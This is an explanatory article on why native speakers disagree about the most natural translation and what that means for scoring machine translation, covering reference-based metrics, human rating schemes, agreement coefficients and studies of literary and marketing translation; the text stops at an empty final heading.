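# Disagreement among native speakers about the most natural translation, and what it means for evaluating language models

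## Translation, naturalness and the ways output is scored

The German sentence "Da kann man nichts machen", said when the last train has gone or a concert has sold out, has several good English translations, including "There is nothing we can do about it", "It can't be helped" and "Nothing to be done". Fluent speakers who compare good translations of the same text often prefer different ones, and translators given the same sentence rarely write the same thing. This makes it harder to evaluate machine translation, which is now done mostly by large language models. Much automatic scoring compares a program's output with a single human translation.

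### Three English versions of one German sentence

Word for word, the sentence is "there can one nothing do". *Da* refers loosely to the situation, and *man* is a pronoun for people in general. The phrase is everyday German and appears in the exercises for the sixth episode of *Jojo sucht das Glück*, Deutsche Welle's series for learners. The dictionary entry that Academic.ru reposts gives two further translations, "there's nothing you can do (about it)" and "it's (just) one of those things", so a list of three is incomplete. The English phrases can also translate other German sentences. An old phrase book at Project Gutenberg gives "It can't be helped" for "Es läßt sich nicht ändern" ("it cannot be changed").

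"There is nothing we can do about it" suits a speaker who shares the problem with the listener or who speaks for an organisation, like a clerk at an airline desk, and it fits best when somebody has just asked for help. "It can't be helped" is a set phrase of consolation for a small misfortune that has already happened. It implies that nobody is to blame, and some people will find it a little old-fashioned. "Nothing to be done" leaves out the subject and the main verb. It works for a laconic character in a novel but would look curt in a letter to a customer.

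Much of the difference comes from how translators handle the German pronoun *man*. English has no everyday pronoun with the same function, so a translator either decides who *man* refers to or uses a construction that leaves those people out. Louda (2021), in *English translation counterparts of the German pronoun man*, counted how translators rendered 247 examples, about half from European Parliament debates and half from fiction by Franz Kafka and Günter Grass.

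| English counterpart of *man* | Parliament (127) | Fiction (120) |
|---|---|---|
| passive, as in "it can't be helped" | 33 | 28 |
| "we" | 33 | 4 |
| "they" | 3 | 26 |
| "you" | 6 | 16 |
| infinitive or similar, as in "nothing to be done" | 13 | 4 |
| "one" | 4 | 1 |
| anything else | 35 | 41 |

Politicians who say *man* often include themselves and their audience, while in the fiction the word mostly refers to other people. So "we" is often a natural translation in a speech but would often be wrong in Kafka. The samples are small and come from a bachelor's thesis, and one translator produced both Kafka texts. The counts also pool many different sentences, so they cannot show that any particular sentence could have been translated either way. They do show how much the translation depends on context, and a test set may include very little context with each sentence.

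### Adequacy, fluency and naturalness

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) give the traditional definitions of adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is the extent to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Fluency is whether the translation is grammatical, natural and acceptable in the target language. A reader who knows no German can judge the fluency of an English translation, but judging its adequacy requires access to the German source. "Never mind" is fluent and could turn up in the same conversation about the missed train. But it translates a different phrase, "das macht nichts", and loses the idea that action would be useless.

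Naturalness is a stricter standard than fluency. It is how much a translation reads like text that a native speaker would write unprompted in the same situation. A fourth rendering, "One can do nothing about that", keeps the full meaning and is grammatical, so it is adequate, and fluent in the narrow sense, but hardly anybody would say it on a station platform. The translators in Louda's sample chose "one" only five times out of 247.

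*Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) scores naturalness on a seven-point scale. A translation that reads adequately but without full native fluency gets four points, and only one that is "indistinguishable from original target-language writing" gets seven. Researchers use the word "translationese" for output that carries the meaning but still sounds translated. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found substantial patterns of it in more than 40% of translations by GPT-4. That model dates from 2023, so the figure can't be applied to current systems, but it shows that a capable model can convey the meaning and still write stiffly.

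The words "in that situation" matter in this definition because the same English sentence can be natural from a friend and unnatural from an insurance company. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared tasks compare systems and metrics, accounts for this by defining an error-free passage as one that needs no correction for fluency or meaning and has no faults in style, register or locale.

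### Who counts as a native speaker

This definition of naturalness depends on native speakers. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes them as the standard that models should ideally match in any language. But the term "native speaker" is much less clearly defined than it sounds. As Vulchanova, Vulchanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test*, language research has long used the native speaker as a benchmark, and has usually imagined someone who speaks only one language.

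Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found no agreed definition of "native speaker". Some researchers define it by a person's history (which language came first, at what age, in what surroundings), some by proficiency, and some by identity, and a person may meet one of these definitions but not another. One of the paper's example profiles is Amy, 23, who was born in Hong Kong and moved to Toronto at the age of two. Her first language was Cantonese, but she now uses English for almost everything except talking to her parents, and she does not fully identify as a native speaker of either language. Amy would probably judge English translations well, yet she would be excluded if recruiters required English as a first language. Under the same rule, she might be accepted to judge Cantonese, although she does not consider herself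 fluent in it.

Native speakers' judgments of what sounds natural also vary by region. WMT (2026) name some target languages by variety, such as Egyptian Arabic, Eastern Armenian and the Traditional Chinese of Taiwan. A Moroccan rater who grew up with Arabic may still be the wrong person to judge what sounds natural in Cairo. English has smaller regional differences, which the dictionary entry at Academic.ru repeatedly marks. For example, a family is "getting on" in Britain and "getting along" in America. Judgments also vary with age. The phrase book that offers "It can't be helped" also translates a German sentence about a scolding as "He talked to him like a Dutch uncle", which few young speakers would think of today.

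A workable definition of a native speaker for evaluation would be a person who learned the target language in childhood, uses it daily now, and knows the variety that the intended readers speak. Published studies often give too little information to check this. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks (jobs in which people label or rate text) from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported the annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of the tasks and their training for 18.7%. Studies that evaluate models disclosed less than studies that build datasets. The raters may still have been suitable, but when two studies disagree about what speakers find natural, a reader often cannot tell whether they asked the same kind of speaker. Multilingual test data has the same gap. For sub-Saharan Africa, *The State and Fate of Multilingual,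 Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) could confirm native annotators in only about 45% of 543 cases, with a large share unknown.

### Three families of scoring

The first family uses a program, called a metric, to score output by comparing it with a reference translation, usually one made by a human. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that the two texts share. Newer ones such as BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET use neural networks, in some cases trained on human ratings, to detect similar meaning in different words. All of them are based on the assumption that agreement with a human translation is evidence of quality. References are expensive, and the supply is changing. For its 2026 metrics task, WMT (2026) said that any references would be machine output that people had post-edited, or that programs had selected and reviewed ("pseudo-references"), and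 that many language pairs would have none.

The second family, reference-free metrics, takes only the source and the translation as input. The older name for this is quality estimation. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare translations, can also work this way. Without a reference, the metric can't reward a translation for matching the reference's wording, though training may still bias it toward some wordings. Gain and colleagues argue that this should be the main way of measuring adequacy, since adequacy is by definition a relation to the source. They also note that these metrics often agree less well with human ratings, which is partly why most researchers have treated them as a fallback for when no reference is available.

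Human judgment is the third family, and the other two depend on it because researchers test a metric by checking how well its scores track human ones. In the simplest method, direct scoring, a rater reads the translation and gives it a number, commonly from 0 to 100. WMT has such data from 2016 to 2022. But two raters who think a translation is equally good can still score it differently, with one giving it 70 and the other 85.

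With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters list a translation's errors instead of giving an overall impression. They assign each error a category, such as mistranslation or awkward style, and a severity. The score is the weighted sum of the errors. A common weighting is one penalty point for a minor error and five for a major one, so "One can do nothing about that" might get one point for style, and "Never mind" five for its meaning.

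Error Span Annotation (ESA) sits between these two methods. The rater marks spans with minor or major errors, without sorting them into categories, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first is meant to make the rater read closely before scoring. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people judged that year; the other two had MQM. For 2026, WMT moved to a contrastive version, in which the rater sees three systems' translations at once.

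In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two translations of the same text and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. WMT's human data from 2008 to 2015 are similar but rank several outputs against each other. A pairwise choice doesn't measure absolute quality, since the better of two translations can still be bad, but it is sensitive to small differences. A rater who finds no error in "It can't be helped" or in "Nothing to be done" must give both a perfect MQM score, even if they prefer one, while ESA leaves some room for a preference in the final score. A pairwise choice without ties requires raters to state a preference, which reveals any disagreement between them.

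### Scoring a segment and ranking systems

A segment is the stretch of text that receives one score. In WMT's data, it was a single sentence up to 2024 and is now a passage of several sentences. Segment-level scoring rates the quality of one translation of a segment. System-level scoring combines these scores over a whole test set to determine which system translates better.

WMT is best known for ranking translation systems. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes how WMT has run shared tasks since 2006, releasing new test sets each year on which academic and commercial systems compete. The 2025 general task covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, with human evaluation for half of the pairs.

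A metric can be poor at scoring individual segments and still decent at ranking systems. For example, it might undervalue "It can't be helped" in one segment and overvalue some other phrase in the next. If such errors affect all systems equally, they largely cancel out over a thousand segments. If they consistently favour the same system, they don't cancel out, and a larger test set only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might be biased towards systems that generate many candidate translations and use a metric to pick one, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. For 2026, WMT's organisers decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

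### One person's wording as the standard

Evaluation against a single reference can consistently penalize good translations. Suppose the reference for a German sentence is "There is nothing we can do about it". "It can't be helped" and "Nothing to be done" each share only one word with it. "There is something we can do about it" matches seven of the eight words but means the opposite. A metric that counts shared words therefore ranks the mistranslation far above both good translations. The difference between "It can't be helped" and the reference reflects only how two people would phrase the same idea, but it lowers the score as if it were a defect.

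References can also specify things that the source leaves open. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. A translator may have to choose one reading, and a system that produces the other then loses points even though its translation is consistent with the source. The "we" in "There is nothing we can do about it" is a milder case, because the German doesn't specify who is unable to do anything.

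Neural metrics reduce the problem because they can recognise paraphrases, and some, including COMET, use the source as well as the reference. Gain and colleagues took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with that of an unrelated sentence. For German into English, COMET's average score was 0.89 with the correct inputs, 0.85 with the wrong source and 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs they tested, the wrong reference lowered the score on average more than ten times as much as the wrong source. These results show that COMET relies mainly on the reference even when it also has the source. They don't measure how many points "It can't be helped" would lose in practice, because an unrelated sentence is a much harsher test than a translator with different habits.

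## How many good translations one sentence has

The five-word German sentence "Da kann man nichts machen" has at least five English translations, and a sentence of ordinary length can have millions. Some researchers have asked annotators to list every translation they would accept. Others have collected different people's translations of the same sentence and measured how much they overlap. Neither approach measures preference, because a translator who writes "It can't be helped" may still prefer "There is nothing we can do about it" on seeing it. Separate experiments measure how often fluent speakers prefer different translations.

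### How the choices multiply

Take the German sentence "Das Geschäft antwortete schnell und entschuldigte sich für den Fehler". One translation is "The shop replied quickly and apologised for the mistake". Four of its words have easy substitutes:

- shop, store, retailer
- replied, responded, answered
- quickly, promptly, swiftly
- mistake, error, slip-up

If any option in one slot can go with any option in the others, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sentences, all with the same structure. With three options per slot, five slots would give 243 sentences, ten would give 59,049, and twenty would give about 3.5 billion.

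In practice the choices are rarely that free. A translator who finds the informal "slip-up" odd next to "retailer" would strike out the nine sentences that contain both, which leaves 72. Grammar limits the combinations more strictly. *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2013) discusses the sentence "The city council approved a new regulation". It gives two ways of naming the council, three of saying "approved" and three of saying "regulation", which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions in English.

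Czech has 18 as well, but the words have to agree. One Czech term for the council is feminine and the other is neuter, so each verb needs two forms. Each verb also requires its object in a different grammatical case, so each of the three object phrases needs three forms. A program that combined all these forms blindly would produce 2 × 6 × 9 = 108 sentences, 90 of them ungrammatical.

### Attempts to list every translation

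*HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a tool that lets annotators record these combinations without typing out each sentence. The annotator starts with a short phrase and puts all its translations on a "card". For the Spanish "primer ministro", the card holds "prime minister", "PM", "premier", "head of government" and so on. A larger card for "the Italian prime minister" has two patterns, one with "Italian" in front and one ending in "of Italy". Each pattern has a slot that any wording from the smaller card can fill. The annotator keeps nesting cards this way until they cover the whole sentence, which produces a network in which every path from start to finish is one translation.

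The annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. They worked from three kinds of starting material, and network size differed enormously among the three.

| What the annotator started from | Median translations, Arabic | Median translations, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| the original sentence (native speakers of the foreign language) | 770,000 | 100,000 |
| one English translation (native English speakers) | 140 million | 170 million |
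| four English translations (native English speakers) | 590 million | 7.8 billion |

These figures are for one annotator, who needed two to two and a half hours per sentence. When the researchers merged the networks of all the annotators, the medians rose to 21 billion for Arabic and 26 billion for Chinese. When the program could also insert one annotator's phrases into another's sentences, they rose to 210 billion for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese.

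These counts depend on who did the work and what they had in front of them, as well as on the sentence. The Chinese sentences were the same in all three rows of the table, yet the count changed by a factor of 78,000. The counts still give an order of magnitude. Thirteen independent three-way choices produce about 1.6 million sentences, and thirteen such choices are easy to find in 24 words.

Even the merged networks were incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu compared four human translations of each sentence with the nearest path in its network. On average, matching that path took about one edit for every five words for Arabic (19%) and one for every three for Chinese (34%), which they called "somewhat disappointing". About half of the edits were trivial, such as an optional "the", a "that" where the network had "this", or a variant spelling. The rest were differences that the people who built the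 networks had missed despite spending several hours listing translations.

Bojar and colleagues tried the same thing for Czech, using a tool that enforces grammatical agreement between words. Six translators worked on 50 English sentences from a WMT test set and produced 77 sets of translations, typically spending one to two hours per sentence. Translators who wrote their alternatives as simple program code averaged about 255,000 translations per sentence, and those who used a web page averaged about 49,000, so the method affected the count here too. The published dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15,431,447 Czech sentences, or roughly 300,000 per English sentence.

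For 25 of the sentences, two translators each made a set of translations. On average, only 4.4% of the combined translations appeared in both sets. All the translators could look at several existing translations for ideas, which should have made their sets more similar. Since the sets overlapped so little even with tens or hundreds of thousands of acceptable translations in each, both translators probably left out most of the possible ones.

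Even a short sentence can have a huge number of acceptable translations. The language-learning app Duolingo grades learners' translations against lists its translators maintain. According to Duolingo's *Using AI to open up bottlenecks in course content creation*, "Unfortunately, someone put my wool sweater in the dryer" had more than six billion accepted Chinese translations, because many word choices could be combined with many word orders.

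### What people actually write

Nobody will ever write most of those six billion sentences. To find out how much people vary in practice, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, had ten translators each translate 500 English sentences into French, and did the same for German. They measured the overlap between versions with BLEU, which gives identical translations a score of 100. Two human translations of the same sentence scored 44.5 on average in French and 32.1 in German. BLEU counts matching sequences of up to four words, and one substitution breaks several of them, so these scores aren't percentages of shared words. But both are far below 100, which shows that translators' versions of the same sentence differed considerably.

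Convention can narrow the range a great deal. The same paper mentions a stage direction from the European Parliament's records, "(The President cut off the speaker)", which occurs almost 800 times in a collection of English and French texts and has 36 different French versions. That is a small number for a sentence translated so often, though still more than one might expect for a set phrase.

For a public competition in 2020, Duolingo released thousands of English prompts with their accepted translations into five languages, each weighted by how many learners gave it. The learners were studying English and translated the prompts into a language they already knew. According to *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education* (Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues, 2020), the weight of an answer given by *c* learners is √*c* + 1, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all accepted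 answers. The square root reduces the lead of popular answers, and the added 1 gives some weight even to answers that no learner gave.

Duolingo (2020) printed the complete weights for two Portuguese examples, so we can run the formula backwards to recover the response counts. "Is my explanation clear?" has 16 accepted translations. The most common one, "minha explicação está clara?", has a published weight of 0.267 but accounts for 808 of 1,383 responses, or 58%. For "this is my fault", which has 24 accepted translations, the most common one accounts for 391 of 847 responses, or 46%, and six of the 24 never appeared in learners' responses.

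The first example also shows how one answer can dominate a set that grew by multiplication. Its 16 translations come from four choices with two options each:

- Portuguese has two verbs for "is", and 72% of the responses used *está* rather than *é*.
- The article *a* before "my" is optional, and 84% left it out.
- "Explanation" can be *explicação* or *explanação*, and 96% chose the former.
- The verb can come first or after the subject, and 97% put it after.

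If the four choices were independent, the most popular combination would make up 0.72 × 0.84 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 56%, of responses, close to the actual 58%. No one chose all four unpopular options. Each choice doubles the number of possible sentences, but most of the new sentences are very rare.

How far one answer dominates depends on the sentence. For "please don't smoke" in Portuguese, the top answer has a weight of 0.663 and the next one 0.030, which means learners gave the first over 400 times as often as the second. By contrast, Bremerman, Khayrallah and colleagues (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation n-best Lists*, cite the prompt "I will feel well", which has 480 accepted Japanese translations. The top one has a weight of only 0.015 and the next one 0.008. The formula makes this distribution look more even than it is, because it gives each of the 480 some weight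 even if nobody used it, but the choices are clearly much more spread out than for the Portuguese prompts.

The number of good translations also depends on the language. Mayhew and colleagues calculated the score a perfect system would get if it could return only the one, five or ten most common answers to each prompt. The score combines the correctness of the answers with the share of the total weight they cover, and a system gets 1 only if it returns every accepted translation.

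| Language | Average accepted translations per prompt | Score with top answer | Score with top five | Score with top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 56 | 0.387 | 0.692 | 0.789 |
| Hungarian | 63 | 0.372 | 0.643 | 0.735 |
| Portuguese | 132 | 0.340 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Korean | 280 | 0.101 | 0.266 | 0.350 |
| Japanese | 342 | 0.090 | 0.231 | 0.302 |

Ten answers account for most of the weight in Vietnamese, but not in Japanese or Korean. Duolingo attributes the large sets of answers in these two languages to their many levels of formality, which an English prompt usually doesn't specify.

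But the prompts are short, and the learners wanted the app to mark them right, which probably pushed them towards literal answers. Professional translators working on a newspaper article would probably agree less often. The accepted lists also have gaps. For "I exercise", about half of the competing systems translated "I" as *boku*, a Japanese pronoun that sounds youthful or masculine. This is arguably correct, but the list didn't include it.

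### Variety in what language models produce

A language model can also translate the same sentence many times. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely words.

In 2018, Ott and colleagues found that random samples from their translation models varied more than human translations did. The average BLEU between pairs of samples was 28.6 for French and 24.2 for German, against 44.5 and 32.1 between pairs of human translations (a lower BLEU means less overlap). Even 10,000 samples per sentence covered only about a quarter of the total probability the French model assigned to possible outputs. Much of the extra variety was of poor quality. *What Comes Next?* (2023), which studied text generation in general, found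 that models varied more than people in open-ended tasks but less in more constrained ones.

Newer models can vary the wording with less damage to the meaning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, sampled ten translations per sentence from 22 systems at a temperature of 0.5. The wording differed within each group of ten, but for most systems the average scores on automatic measures of meaning stayed within ten percentage points of the score for the system's normal single output. At higher temperatures, the wording varied more and the meaning scores fell. No people checked the translations, so the claim that the meaning survived depends on the accuracy of those measures.

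The variety of translations also depends on how the model is asked for them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *Ladders in Chaos*, generated up to 30 translations per sentence with two Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They either drew the translations independently or repeatedly asked the model, in a single conversation, to "translate again for a better version". Asking again produced a more diverse pool, especially in the first few rounds, presumably because the model's earlier translations were in its context.

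Neither experiment estimates how much human translators would differ. Thirty samples from one model all reflect the same training, and the experimenter can make them more or less alike by changing the temperature.

### Acceptable translations are not equally good

The lists described above contain translations that somebody was willing to accept, sometimes by a low standard. Dreyer and Marcu took the 1,836 sentences from their networks that were closest to real human and machine translations and showed them to three English speakers. At least one speaker judged the sentence grammatical in 90% of cases. The other 10% failed even this lenient test, some because of small errors such as "US force" instead of "US forces". Nobody has checked the billions of other sentences in the networks, which are further from real translations.

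Bojar and colleagues say that their definition of equivalent meaning for the Czech sets "is not strict". They allowed small differences if a human translator could reasonably pick either version. In their example, they treat "approved" as interchangeable with "gave blessing to", and "regulation" with "directive". A reader of a local newspaper might not mind the second substitution, but regulations and directives are different kinds of legislation in European Union law.

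Mayhew and colleagues write that all of Duolingo's accepted answers are technically correct but that usually only a few are the most fluent or idiomatic. They estimate which ones from how often learners give each answer. Frequency is only a rough guide to quality, since a literal answer can be common just because it comes to mind first.

Wu and colleagues used a reference-free metric to pick the best of 30 translations from each of two pools, one made by asking the model again and the other by sampling independently. People then compared the picks for one of the Qwen3 models. Averaged over five target languages, the picks made by asking again were more fluent and had better style, while the independent samples were more accurate.

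## How often fluent speakers choose different translations

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of avid readers to compare a human and a machine translation of the opening of the same novel. The two readers chose the same version for only 6 of 15 novels, slightly fewer than the seven or eight expected by chance. Speakers agreed more often in some other studies and in other parts of this one, particularly when one translation had obvious faults. The results are hard to compare because researchers measure agreement in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

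### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, and it can be high by chance. Suppose two readers each compare 100 pairs of translations, each pair made up of a human and a machine version. Each reader picks the human version 90 times, and they pick the same version in 84 pairs, so their raw agreement is 84%. If they had chosen independently, they would both have picked the human version in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and the machine version in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement by chance.

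Chance-corrected coefficients take this into account:

coefficient = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. In the example, the coefficient is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The four coefficients in common use differ mainly in how they calculate expected agreement.

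- **Scott's pi** pools the answers of both raters, squares each category's share of the total, and adds up the squares.
- **Cohen's kappa** keeps the raters separate and multiplies their individual shares. If one rater picks the human version 70% of the time and the other 50%, kappa expects 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% agreement. Pi uses the pooled share of 60% and expects 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** works like pi with a correction for small samples. It also allows for more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, on which a 4 and a 5 count as closer than a 1 and a 5.
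- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that chance agreement falls as the answers become more one-sided. For a choice between two options it is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the pooled share of one option. AC2 is the version for ordered scales.

With two options, the expected agreements for pi and AC1 add up to 100%. If the votes are evenly split, both are 50% and the two coefficients are equal. The more one-sided the votes, the further apart the coefficients are. In the example, the expected agreement for AC1 is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so AC1 is 0.80, while pi is 0.11.

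Both numbers are correct. AC1 counts the two readers' strong shared preference for the human translations as agreement. Pi measures whether they agree on the exceptions, and they rarely do. Each reader picked the machine version ten times, but they both picked it for the same item only twice.

### Fifteen novels, two readers each

Ferstler and colleagues used the openings of 15 recent novels with published English translations, five each from French, Polish and Japanese. Each excerpt was about 8,000 words. Two AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), translated each excerpt in pieces, then reviewed and revised the result.

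The 15 readers read between 12 and 120 books a year, and 13 of them were native speakers of English. Each reader evaluated two novels. For each one, they read one complete version and answered questions about it, did the same for the other version, and then said which they would rather continue reading. At least a day later, they compared the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words. They did not know which version was which, and they judged only the English, so a mistranslation would have bothered them only if it read badly or made no sense.

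In the 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation 19 times and the machine one 11 times, a lead too small to rule out chance. When they compared passages, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 judgments (68%), a statistically significant lead.

The published AC1 for whole excerpts can be worked out from these totals. The human translations' share is 19/30 = 0.633, so the expected agreement is 2 × 0.633 × 0.367 = 0.464. The observed agreement is 6/15 = 0.400, and

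(0.400 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464) = −0.120

For Scott's pi, the agreement expected by chance is 0.633² + 0.367² = 0.536, so pi is (0.400 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536), or about −0.29. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for small samples, is about −0.25. Cohen's kappa doesn't fit this design because it assumes the same two raters throughout, and the pairs of readers changed from novel to novel.

Readers disagreed on nine novels, which accounts for nine votes for human translations and nine for machine translations. The remaining ten votes for human translations must come from five novels on which both readers agreed, and the remaining two for machine translations from one such novel.

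A negative coefficient suggests that readers disagreed more often than chance would predict, but 15 novels are too few to establish that. The exact 95% confidence interval for agreement on 6 of 15 novels runs from 16% to 68%. If the expected agreement stays at 0.464, this corresponds to an AC1 between −0.56 and 0.40.

The design may also have lowered agreement a little. For each novel, one reader started with the human version and the other with the machine version, so any general tendency to favour the version read first (or last) would make the two readers disagree more often. Ferstler and colleagues found no significant effect of reading order, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in 30 comparisons.

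The passages give a more reliable estimate. The table's pi values follow from the published agreement and AC1 values, since the levels of chance agreement expected under pi and AC1 add up to 1.

| What the two readers compared | Same choice | AC1 | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole excerpts (15) | 40.0% | −0.120 | −0.29 |
| all passages (386) | 63.7% | 0.355 | 0.17 |
| passages neither reader called similar in quality | 72.2% | 0.546 | 0.28 |
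| passages where both saw a clear difference | 79.5% | 0.667 | 0.47 |

Both readers chose the human version in 191 of the 386 passages and the machine version in 55. They disagreed on the other 140, more than a third of the total. By Scott's pi, most of the agreement between them would be expected by chance from two readers with the same overall preference.

The 386 passages are not independent tests. Readers chose the machine version between 4% and 88% of the time, depending on the novel. For *Hooked*, by Asako Yuzuki, both readers consistently preferred the machine translation. Two people who prefer the same version throughout a novel will agree on most of its passages, even if they like that version for different reasons.

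The phrases that readers marked as good or poor suggest that they often had different reasons for their choices. Only about 31% of the marked phrases overlapped with one the other reader had marked, and about 22% both overlapped and had the same label. Even when both readers chose the same version of a passage, only 26% of the marked phrases overlapped and had the same label.

The readers disagreed because they noticed different things, not because they were careless. In 91.5% of judgments without a tie, readers chose the version in which they had marked more good words, after subtracting the poor ones.

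In *Needle's Eye*, by Wiesław Myśliwski, the machine version has "his legs refuse obedience" where the human translator wrote "your legs won't do what they're told to". One reader commented that they understood the machine's phrase but found the translator's much easier and more natural. Elsewhere, readers preferred the machine's wording, such as "bento containers" over "plastic containers".

### Preference and the belief that a human wrote it

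In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers thought the version they preferred was the human one. This includes all 11 comparisons in which they preferred the machine translation and 17 of the 19 in which they preferred the human one. So they identified the machine version correctly in only 17 comparisons, close to the 15 expected from guessing.

A reader who decides early that a text is machine-made may read the rest of it less charitably. Or the reader may dislike one version more and conclude that it is the machine's. Twelve of the 15 readers said they had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to detect, which would encourage that conclusion. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because readers guessed the origin of each version after reading it and before comparing the versions.

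If readers' beliefs about which translation is the machine's shape their preferences, those beliefs would also help explain why readers disagree. Their guesses are barely better than chance, so two readers would often guess differently. Some readers relied on signs such as dashes, or on the idea that AI avoids swearing, and did no better than chance. Five of the 13 who guessed wrong cited voice or emotional tone, compared with two of the 17 who guessed right. Those five had found the human translation flat or mechanical and taken it for the machine's.

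An evaluation that tells raters where each translation comes from could measure their opinion of AI as well as of the text. Hiding the source doesn't fully solve this, because raters will still guess.

### Automatic scores that favoured the other version

Ferstler and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores matched the readers' choices. They used two reference-free metrics, COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, and an LLM judge called LiTransProQA, which answers a list of questions about a literary translation. All three gave the machine translations better average scores than the human ones. COMETKiwi, for instance, averaged 0.760 for the machine versions and 0.722 for the human versions.

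The researchers compared the scores with the readers' judgments using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two rankings order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The values ranged from −0.075 to −0.318, so the scores were slightly more likely to disagree with the readers' choices than to agree with them.

Disagreement between readers does not explain this failure of the metrics. The correlations were the same when Ferstler and colleagues kept only the passages on which both readers agreed. When readers clearly agreed, they usually chose the human translation, but the metrics still scored the machine translation higher.

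LiTransProQA gave the machine translations an average score of 0.996 out of 1, against 0.920 for the human translations. This was predictable, because the agents that produced the machine translations had checked their drafts with a modified version of LiTransProQA and revised the passages that failed. The agents did not use the other two metrics this way. But those metrics compare each translation with the source, which the readers never saw, so they may have given the human translations lower scores for departing from the original in ways that readers enjoyed.

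### Five native speakers in each of 15 languages

Two readers per novel are enough to show that people disagree, but not to tell whether one of them is unusual. For *Be My Cheese?* (2026), Van Doren, Ford and colleagues recruited five native speakers for each of 15 languages, all living in the region whose variety they judged. Seven language models had translated five English marketing emails full of puns, idioms and American references, such as a cheese shop's email with the subject line "Will you brie mine?". The raters scored the translations of whole emails and of 25 selected phrases from 0 (serious failures) to 3 (very good or nearly perfect).

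Across all languages, Krippendorff's alpha for the phrases was 0.448 and AC2 was 0.412. AC2 gives partial credit for scores that are close together. With that credit, the observed agreement was 0.756 and the expected agreement was 0.585, so AC2 is (0.756 − 0.585) / (1 − 0.585) = 0.412.

Exact matches were less common than you might expect from that 0.756. Depending on the language and model, two raters gave an item the same score 38% to 73% of the time, and all five did so 8% to 50% of the time. The scale has four points, so two raters choosing at random would match about 25% of the time.

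The results for individual languages depend heavily on the coefficient. Alpha ranged from 0.27 for Mandarin and Hindi to 0.57 for Dutch, so Van Doren and colleagues describe agreement in Mandarin and Hindi as lower. But Hindi has the highest AC2 of the 15 languages, at 0.64. Afrikaans has an alpha of 0.50 and an AC2 of only 0.15, so Hindi speakers agreed less than Afrikaans speakers by alpha but more by AC2. The 95% interval for the Hindi AC2 also runs from 0.20 to 1, so these figures do not support ranking the languages by how much their speakers agree.

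The emails are an unusually hard test because Van Doren and colleagues chose phrases with no straightforward equivalent. A rater has to decide whether a lost pun is a serious failure or an acceptable sacrifice, a question that would come up less often with ordinary news text.

### Ranking, then and now

Rankings don't depend on how strictly each rater scores. In *Discourse Dependency* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), professional translators ranked four Korean versions of about 1,000 English segments from best to worst, with ties allowed. One version was a professional's revision of a draft, and language models produced the other three. Two translators independently ranked the versions of each segment.

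The average Kendall's tau between their rankings of the four versions was 0.37. Tau is the share of pairs of versions that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.37 would mean the same order for about 68.5% of pairs. That is close to the 63.7% agreement on passages from the novels, although these raters were translators who could see the source. Kim and colleagues had selected documents in which the versions differed most, so raters might agree less on typical documents.

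Kim and colleagues describe their figure as consistent with the ranking evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues ran in 2007 at the workshop that later became WMT. If so, agreement between people who rank translations has changed little in almost two decades, even though translations have improved greatly and the decline in obvious errors might be expected to reduce agreement. But the languages, raters and statistics vary too much between such evaluations to say whether agreement has fallen.

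### Meaning and naturalness

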